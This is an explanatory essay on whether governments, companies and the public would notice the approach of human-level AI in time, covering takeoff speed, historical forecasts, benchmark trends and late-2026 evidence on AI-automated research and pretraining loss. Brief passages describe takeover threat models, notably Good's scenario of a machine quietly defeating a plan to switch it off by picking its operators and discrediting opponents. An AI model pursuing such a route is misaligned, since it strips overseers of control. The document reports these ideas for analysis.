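# Would society notice the approach of human-level AI and respond in time?

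## What does it mean to have warning of human-level AI?

Human-level AI could do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether such machines are possible, when they might arrive and how they would affect society. A narrower dispute is whether governments, companies and the public would see human-level AI coming and do anything useful in the time they had. Optimists expect progress to be gradual and powerful people to act out of self-interest. Pessimists expect ambiguous signs and a slow response, and some of them think machines could go far beyond human ability before anyone caught up.

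### Human level, superhuman level and the gap between them

What counts as warning of human-level AI depends largely on how "human level" is defined. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* cites older surveys that asked AI researchers about machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Many researchers gave this a substantial probability within 10 to 40 years. Other surveys use a stricter definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI could meet the weaker definition years before the stricter one, while plenty of people still outperform it. By the time it masters the last task needed for HLMI, it will probably be vastly superhuman at most of the others, as the grant-maker Coefficient Giving points out. An observer who waits for HLMI may therefore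 feel that AI has already passed human level. Coefficient Giving allows for an exception, in which the abilities that matter most for improving AI are the last to reach human level.

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, greatly exceeds the best humans in most fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Wilks (2019), defines it as superior across many very general domains, because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess. Bostrom lists its attributes as speed, collectivity and quality. Wilks doubts that speed alone could be enough, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent.

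The transition from human-level to superhuman AI is called takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts days or months. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates why the difference matters by imagining a takeoff so slow that some people are still smarter than the machines fifty years after the machines reach average human intelligence. People could spend those decades working with the machines as equals, testing and retesting their programming, and building institutions for cooperation. Planning now would then have little point, because later generations would have far more to plan with. A takeoff of a few weeks would leave no time for any of this, so people would need to make their preparations before it began. Estimates of how long takeoff would last differ enormously.

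Warning signs also differ in kind. A *fire alarm*, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term, is a sign of capability that makes it common knowledge that human-level AI is near, and makes it socially acceptable to act on that. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger believable. A program that did a research chemist's job for a month would hurt nobody, but it might serve as a fire alarm. A crude trading program that wiped out a pension fund would frighten many people, but it would be almost no evidence of how close human-level AI was. Someone who expects society to get a warning could mean either kind, and evidence that one will occur is weak evidence that the other will.

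### A time budget

The *warning interval* is the time from the first sign that could justify action to the point after which action is too late. It has two parts: the lead time before human-level AI arrives, and the gap between its arrival and superhuman AI. Against it stand three delays. Recognition lag is the time from a visible sign to its acceptance by enough decision-makers to act. Decision lag runs from acceptance to an adopted law, agreement or plan, and implementation lag from adoption to a measure that works in practice. Preparation succeeds only if

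recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag ≤ lead time + gap.

This is a way to express claims about technical progress, politics and takeoff in the same unit, years, so that readers can compare them. It is not a result from the literature.

Suppose that recognition takes one year, decision one year and implementation two, so the full response takes four years. Suppose also that the gap after human-level AI is two years. If the first sign that could justify action appears only when human-level AI does, the warning interval is two years and preparation finishes two years late. If the same sign appears three years earlier, the interval is five years and preparation finishes a year early. A two-year lead would be exactly enough. If recognition took three years instead of one, however, preparation would finish a year late even with a three-year lead.

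The sum simplifies real cases. The lags may overlap, since engineers can start on a safeguard before any legislature has voted for it. People might lose control before AI is superhuman in every field, or still be able to regain it for some time after. A more serious difficulty is that the terms depend on one another. A sign so clear that everyone accepted it at once would eliminate the recognition lag, but signs that clear probably come late, when little of the lead time is left. Earlier signs leave more time to respond, but it is easier to disagree about what they mean.

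### How the question arose

Some of the first writers on thinking machines had views about the gap but said little about warning. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) thought it probable that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He imagined resistance from intellectuals afraid for their jobs.

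The mathematician Norbert Wiener addressed the problem of lags more directly. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, starts from the observation that machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks. People may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, so although they can criticise it in theory, "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener argued that avoiding disaster requires human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. His argument applies even to machines below human level, if they act faster than their overseers can understand them.

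I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described the mechanism that most later arguments for a short gap rely on. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), he wrote that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a small percentage on top of that would buy "the baby Newton and better". People could educate such a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than ever before. Good also expected the machines to give political and economic advice, which he thought would be needed to "compensate for the problems created by their own existence", such as unemployment. His guess for the date was 1978.

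Good (1965) gave this idea its standard statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good now thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building it early. This is an odd starting point for the literature on AI risk, and it shows that recognizing a danger did little at the time to suggest a case for delay.

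Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of such machines, and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards. He argued that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the repercussions would be so large that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". He also explained why a plan to switch off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older people who would not worry about losing their jobs, and recommend that they be well paid. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. None of these steps would look like an emergency at the time, so the point after which action is too late could pass unnoticed.

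*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes a 1966 passage in which Cade assumed that political leaders would slowly realise it was possible to build machines with superhuman thinking ability. Cade expected them to then build such machines, because a nation led by one would come to dominate the world and no rival could risk staying behind. If Cade was right, recognising the approach of human-level AI quickly would not be reassuring, because leaders who see it coming may speed it up.

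Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting from which AI research dates itself, was the first of these authors to lay the approach out as a series of steps. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, labelled Dartmouth itself milestone A. The remaining six were:

- B, a general theory of problem solving
- C, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself
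- D, a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns
- E, problem-solving ability near that of a human in the fields for which people designed the machine
- F, capacity near that of the whole computer science community
- G, capacity many times that.

Solomonoff thought milestone B could be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away, with 2 to 25 much more likely. C and D might follow within five or ten years, E a few years after them, F about ten years after E, and G about eleven years after F.

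The last figure comes from a small model. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*, since money times efficiency gives new researchers, and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, since more researchers improve computers faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years, as the industry was then doing. Together the equations give

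d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Growth rises with the square of *c*, so *c* reaches infinity after 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 for *R* = 0.01. With a hundredth of the spending, it takes less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down near that point, most likely because computing costs cannot keep falling exponentially forever. He still thought a hundredfold growth within the eleven years was very likely.

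On this schedule, about thirty years separate milestone B from milestone G, with several unmistakable signs along the way and a gap of two decades. Few later authors have proposed as long a warning interval. Solomonoff was still worried, because a scientific community a hundred times larger would produce a century's worth of inventions, from relativity and the aeroplane to lasers and computers, in a year, and any one of those might take a person years to understand. New technologies had usually entered the culture slowly enough for people to adjust, and even then people had sometimes used them badly. Solomonoff's example was nuclear energy, where people had many years to consider how best to use it and spent enormous sums, but had little of value to show for it. Solomonoff hoped that intelligent machines could help by explaining the new technologies and predicting the results of social action,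 but was not certain that people would use that help wisely. If that is right, good preparation requires the lags to fit inside the interval but is not guaranteed even if they do.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress and existing models of the future stop working. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected many signs of its approach, followed by a very fast transition. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would spread faster. They had once taken decades to reach the wider culture, and Vinge thought it already took about eighteen months, while allowing that this impression could just be a loss of imagination with age. Science-fiction writers had noticed first, because their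 most careful extrapolations now ran into something they could not imagine. The idea of the singularity would become more prominent until it was commonplace.

But the event itself would probably come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Vinge imagined them saying afterwards that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". What followed might take a month or two, or a day or two. So a society could see symptoms and discuss them constantly for decades without learning when to act. Vinge also doubted that knowing would help much. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. The essay adds that Vinge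 would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), a set of notes for a talk, gives the same range.

### The argument for hope

By 2013 the question had become a research topic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser (2013) presented what the post called an argument for hope, crediting its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument was that visible signals will probably precede AI, that the world's leading decision-makers ("elites") will probably respond to those signals with safety measures, and that things will go fine if they do. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument, warned that Shulman did not necessarily endorse its details, and admitted that it was not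 deductively valid as stated.

On this argument, signals are likely because conceptual insights often need years of small adjustments before they produce results, and because performance in vision, speech, games, compression and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. Tests of "human-level performance at X" influence what people believe, and they should become more exhaustive and arrive faster as AI approaches. Researchers could also track systems' ability to improve themselves. If AI succeeds, researchers at the time will probably be able to understand why.

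The post supported the second premise with precedents, citing effective measures against asteroid risk and the large resources devoted to climate change. It also suggested that selfishness might work in humanity's favour on AI, though it may not on climate change, and that decision-makers have access to more and more information. Its arguments for the third premise were more speculative. They were that leaders can find good experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes, that the easiest AI designs to build may be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust, that early AIs could help to solve the safety problems of later ones, and that arms races need not be insurmountable.

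Muehlhauser was "not very comforted" and gave three objections. He argued that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and his examples included the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He put the chance that no visible signals would precede AI at more than 10 percent. He also thought the safety measures that elites did take would probably be insufficient. Each objection corresponds to a premise, and the argument needs every premise to be true, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, conditional on the ones before it, would give all three together about 51 percent. The chance of a good outcome could be higher, since elites might prepare without signals or get lucky without preparing.

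Readers of Muehlhauser's 2013 post quickly found two weak points. The first was the meaning of "signals" in the argument's first premise. One reader asked whether the visible signals had already appeared, given how many tasks machines did better than people, while another had taken "signals" to mean signals of danger. This is the confusion between fire alarms and warning shots. The second was the role of selfishness. One commenter argued that incentives on AI are misaligned in the same way as on climate, because those who hold back bear the burden themselves while the harm from recklessness falls on the whole world. Another replied that AI is different because, if it is a problem at all, it will probably kill the decision-maker too. The first commenter answered that hearing of a personal danger does not automatically change what people do, and recalled a similar conversation at MIRI that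 ended with one person asking another about the reasoning behind a choice to ride motorcycles.

The argument doesn't mention how long its steps take. A further comment raised the worry that by the time signs of human-level AI are visible, there will be even less time than there is now for the basic research that safety requires. On this view, elites could respond to real signals and still be too late.

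*Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser's follow-up in June 2013, collected opinions from people who had written on the subject. Muehlhauser cautions that the sample represents no particular group and is not strong evidence about what is true. Some entries also rest on little evidence. For instance, he inferred Yudkowsky's pessimism about political elites from a remark about whether any political system could make competing AIs safe. But the collection does show where people disagreed, and most of the disagreement was not about whether there would be signs.

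Several of the pessimists expected decision-makers to see the danger and still fail to avert it. The economist James Miller thought that the United States and China might both understand that haste could destroy the world and still race, because each would gain by going fast if the other went slowly. Miller thought companies would be no better placed, and compared them to someone betting on a horse when the world will end if it loses, so a lost bet wouldn't matter. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, without giving reasons. Ken Taylor, a philosopher at Stanford, cited nuclear weapons, which arrived in wartime, when they were unlikely to be used well. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was more divided. Joy feared that humans, who do the right thing only after trying everything else, might this time lose the chance to do it, but was encouraged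 by the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons.

On the other side, Anna Salamon of MIRI thought that AI was probably not close and that people would have done more thinking by the time it came. Salamon also saw a difference from the atomic bomb, since somebody would have benefited from a German victory but nobody benefits from an AI that kills everyone. Jonah Sinick, formerly of GiveWell, noted that armies had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed, and believed that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational and are becoming more so. Commenters strongly criticized that last claim, and Sinick offered little evidence for it.

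The sharpest disagreement was between Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI control, and the cryptographer Wei Dai, who pictured much the same future. Christiano expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that broadly human-competitive AI was coming, and expected researchers and governments to shift their attention accordingly. He thought each hard control problem would follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, and that there would be money in improving control as long as it was unsatisfactory. Dai also considered steady progress in both capability and apparent safety, but thought years of apparent success in controlling AI would lull elites into deploying ever smarter systems and neglecting deeper research. The methods behind that success, such as rewards and punishments, trade and legal institutions, may all work on machines of roughly human intelligence and then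 fail on superhuman ones. Dai thought the deeper research depends on difficult philosophical problems with long lead times, and that the world has too little identifiable philosophical talent for a last-minute Manhattan Project to speed it up.

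## Would there be visible signs before human-level AI arrives?

The argument for hope assumes that visible signals will probably precede human-level AI. Yudkowsky argued against a version of this assumption in 2017. He accepted that there might be signs, which he compared to smoke from under a door, but expected that people could dispute them until the end. He also argued, citing powered flight and nuclear energy, that key technologies have very often seemed decades away only a few years before they arrived, even to the people who built them.

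### Flight and fission

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Two years after that forecast, he helped build the first working aeroplane. Yudkowsky retells the story, and Wright said the mistake had put him off prediction ever since. He made the forecast after a disappointing season of glider trials, in which the brothers' wings gave much less lift than the published tables had led them to expect. It was therefore a discouraged engineer's remark, recalled seven years later. Within months the brothers had built a wind tunnel and made better tables of their own, which was a real sign that flight was close, but hardly anyone else knew of it.

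Yudkowsky's second case needs more correction. He says the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed net energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933, but fission was not discovered until December 1938. According to *The Times* of 12 September 1933, Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms by the methods of the day. At the time, physicists bombarded atoms with accelerated particles, which used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that method but wrong to generalise from it. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and soon thought of a different method, a neutron chain reaction.

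Yudkowsky says that Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Szilard recalled a conversation early that year in which Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. Yudkowsky's number is therefore right, but Fermi was guessing the result of an experiment that nobody had yet done, on whether splitting uranium releases spare neutrons. Teams in New York and Paris had found the neutrons by that spring. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi, a year later, put net power from fission fifty years off, but he admitted he had lost the citation, so that remark should be treated as weak evidence.

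The corrected cases still show that leading experts in a field can be badly wrong about timing, but they are much weaker evidence that breakthroughs arrive without visible signs. In August 1939, more than three years before Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible.

### What only the leading team knows

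Yudkowsky argues more generally that progress depends on peak knowledge, not average knowledge. A technology arrives when the best-informed team can build it, and that team knows things that others don't. Everyone else judges how far off the technology is by how hard the problem looks with the ideas they have, so their estimates are weak evidence of how close the leading team is. Fermi had stopped doubting by the time he was three months from success, because he could see how to do it. Yudkowsky supposes that a physicist outside the project would still have thought a reactor was fifty years off when Fermi's was already running.

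The leading team can also misjudge how far away human-level AI is, because its tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. But researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy. If the work feels equally hard ten years and two years before human-level AI, they can't use that feeling to judge how close it is.

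A forecast can reasonably stay the same until a technology arrives. Suppose the technology needs one more insight, and each year brings a 1-in-20 chance of finding it. The expected wait is 20 years, and it stays at 20 years until the insight comes. Now suppose the technology arrives when some measurable quantity reaches 100, and the quantity rises by five points a year. The wait is eight years when the quantity is at 60 and two years when it is at 90, and anyone who can measure the quantity and knows the threshold can see the wait shrinking. Yudkowsky thinks of human-level AI roughly in the first way, as requiring an unknown number of missing insights, but the argument for hope depends on something closer to the second.

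Three remarks about two technologies cannot decide between these models, because Yudkowsky chose them for their surprise. Other large projects ran roughly to schedule. Apollo met President Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing, and the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan. One could fairly object that those projects had a known route to the goal from early on, and that AI has never had one. Still, we can't estimate how often technology surprises its builders from examples chosen because they were surprising. The three remarks do suggest that an expert's belief that a technology is decades away is weak evidence that it is, which is a reason to worry about any plan to wait until experts think human-level AI is close.

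### Jumps and smooth curves

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 37 technological trends, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives, to find out how often technology jumps. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. In the results, published in 2020, ten events clearly represented more than a century of progress at once, including the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. The sample leaned towards trends in which someone already suspected a jump, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

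A jump in a record can also come with plenty of warning. The *Great Eastern* stood in a London shipyard for years before its launch, and New Yorkers could watch the bridge going up. The first nuclear weapons were built in secret, so most of the world learned of them from the news about Hiroshima. All three were jumps, and the amount of warning depended on who could watch the work. Yudkowsky gave a significant probability to AI arriving as the bomb did, with little sign of it outside the project until the end.

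Measured AI performance has mostly risen in small steps. Single tests are a poor way to check this because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes, most become too easy within months or years. The paper instead puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind. Its highest score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. Eight successive models set new records during that time, and none beat the previous record by more than 2.8 points.

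Smooth progress can still change speed. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Around that time, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. In a separate analysis of four capability measures, Epoch AI found that three had sped up and were best described by two straight lines with a break between them. The fourth, from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because companies had not trained their models for the test's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

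Faster progress can greatly shorten the warning society gets, even without a sudden jump in ability. If a dangerous level of ability is four years away at the current rate, and a full response takes four years, as in the earlier example, the response finishes just in time. If progress then speeds up by 90 percent, that level is only about 2.1 years away, and the response finishes almost two years late. Anyone plotting the curve would still see a nearly straight line for a while, because it takes several new models to distinguish acceleration from noise.

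People can also notice a speed-up and disagree about its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025. The slope roughly doubled each time, and both changes are visible in public data. Many people attributed the second to AI tools helping to build AI, which would make it an early sign of an intelligence explosion. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Both explanations fit the public data, but they have very different implications for how much time is left.

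### Who can see the signs

Some signs have already appeared. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics, shortly before the end, pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers. By 2026 an automated system had generated research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior people at both OpenAI and Anthropic, cite this as an early proof of concept. Their main worry is that machines could take over much of AI companies' research without anyone outside knowing, because the companies use their new systems internally first, including for that research.

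Anthropic has published some of the clearest numbers on how much of its work AI does. As Chan and colleagues report, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The second figure is more informative, because a researcher still has to do the planning when AI writes code to their plan. Anthropic published it in September, about a month after the last measurement. The statements from OpenAI and Google are vaguer. Google says it uses AI in almost all of its coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task", which is too vague to calculate a trend from.

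People can disagree about what precise figures mean, too. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, according to *Notes*, a collection of short research pieces from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one person described a team that could now try more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, code output could grow eightfold while the pace of discovery barely increases.

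The law does little to fill the gaps. Chan and colleagues looked at mandatory reporting rules, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They concluded that existing rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports, to themselves and to independent auditors, on three subjects:

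- whether an intelligence explosion is likely, including how a company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers;
- whether one has begun, including the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient;
- whether people still have control, including how a company oversees its internal systems, how it decides to use them more widely, and what incidents have occurred.

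Reports of this kind would inform governments and auditors, but not necessarily the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company and could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

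Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who had access to it were very uncertain about how to put it together. The peak-knowledge argument suggests that the leading team will know first, but at Anthropic in late 2026, even the people who had the data disagreed about what it meant. There had been an earlier dispute over the quality of evidence in May, when METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

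Outsiders lack AI companies' internal data, so they rely on public evidence. METR's researchers have looked for acceleration in records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security, and in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research and reported that those skills are also getting harder to measure. Such tests can begin only when a company releases a model, and by then the company may have a better one in-house.

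### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows how long an important sign can stay inside a company. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. To test it, developers take text the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

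loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Log-perplexity is the average negative log of the probability a model gives each correct token, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where one of these probabilities is that of "chocolate" after "I really like". *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of 37 and 40 percent for the correct token. The model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 percent.

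On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of pretraining loss for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Outsiders could therefore first measure the change about nine months after it happened. Secrecy accounts for somewhat less than the whole delay, because OpenAI's own staff would also have needed a few more models to be sure of the trend.

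Outsiders were looking for an acceleration during those months. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one led by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell. OpenAI's loss had already begun to fall steeply. Independent research on pretraining could not have revealed this, because it is done at a much smaller scale. For example, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and data from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Such results help explain past progress, but they cannot show what a company has just achieved in private.

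In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), thinks the surprise was smaller than METR's graph makes it look. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and people in the field already knew that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. On this account, the company fixed an old problem, applied the research it had saved up and then used spare computing power. gw offers this as the default hypothesis and does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, attentive outsiders had the qualitative news in March and lacked only the numbers. The graph's steep slope would also be partly catch-up and might not last.

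The numbers also have weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. That change came in 2024, however, so it would do little to explain a bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small.

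A bigger limitation is that loss measures only the first stage of training. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone who saw only that curve in 2025 might have concluded that progress had stalled, even though reinforcement learning was making the models much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates this effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result may not apply to the leading companies' secret models.

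An observer would have needed both the loss and the public capability measures to notice the changes in 2024 and 2026. Scores on the public measures began rising faster in 2024, when the loss was nearly flat, but two of the main indices showed no break in 2026 to match the steep fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis METR offered on 5 December: models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, so better prediction need not raise their scores by a matching amount.

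OpenAI chose to release its record. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Both men were arguing for ways to pace the development of AI. Outsiders got these measurements because people who already had them had become worried enough to publish them. A company with less worried scientists, or more to lose, could have kept its curve private.

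## Would experts and the public agree on what the signs mean?

Since the 1950s, people have named feats that would show machines were close to human intelligence. Machines have since performed many of them, and observers have usually then decided that the feat took less intelligence than they had thought. The tendency to stop calling something AI once a computer can do it is known as the AI effect. Enthusiasts complain that sceptics keep changing the standard.

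In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky thought the sceptics were partly right. People don't know in advance how much intelligence a task needs, or how easily a machine could do it with a shortcut. Among tasks that look equally impressive, machines will tend to first master the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. An early success is therefore evidence about how hard the task was as well as about how capable AI has become.

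A small calculation shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. Suppose two observers both start with a 10 percent chance that AI is within a few years of human level. If it is, they think a machine will pass a certain test with 90 percent probability. If it isn't, a machine can pass only by a shortcut, with probability *s*. After a pass, the chance that AI is close becomes

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9*s*).

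An observer who puts *s* at 5 percent now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that AI is close, while one who puts *s* at 50 percent thinks the chance is one in six. They started with the same opinion about AI and saw the same result, and they disagree now only because they judge the test differently.

The selection argument gets weaker as machines master more tasks. It is a good reason to discount the first few successes on a long list, but when only a few tasks are left, it is less plausible that the whole list was easy.

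### Chess and Go

In 1958 two founders of AI research, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists this among its failures, since Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997. The archive collects only forecasts that came too early, so it can't be used to judge how common such forecasts are. Simon and Newell, with Cliff Shaw, had also suggested that a successful chess machine would have got to the core of human intellectual activity. That was wrong too, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and its methods were of little use for anything but chess.

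In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

Go was expected to be harder for computers than chess, because it has far too many positions to search the way Deep Blue did. Some people worried about AI had listed a computer win at Go among the things they would see shortly before the end, and many experts thought it was still a decade away when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was better evidence than Deep Blue, because it applied fairly general learning methods to a particular game. Ten years later, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributed AI's claimed superhuman performance at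 Go and other tasks to "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts". That is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Yudkowsky's reading has held up better, since neural networks and reinforcement learning are also central to today's models. But he didn't claim that AlphaGo's win showed how many years were left.

### Tests passed in 2025 and 2026

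Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, have largely replaced games as milestones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that the leading ones often saturate, or become too easy to be informative, within two years of release. There is also evidence that questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. (Language models wrote most of the RAND report's first draft, under human direction.)

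The ARC Prize Foundation's tests are meant to avoid such problems. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. AI systems did poorly on the test until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models made a breakthrough. The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. That December, ARC Prize reported a best verified score of 37.6 percent for a commercial model, and by November 2026 the best score in its *Results* was 95.8 percent.

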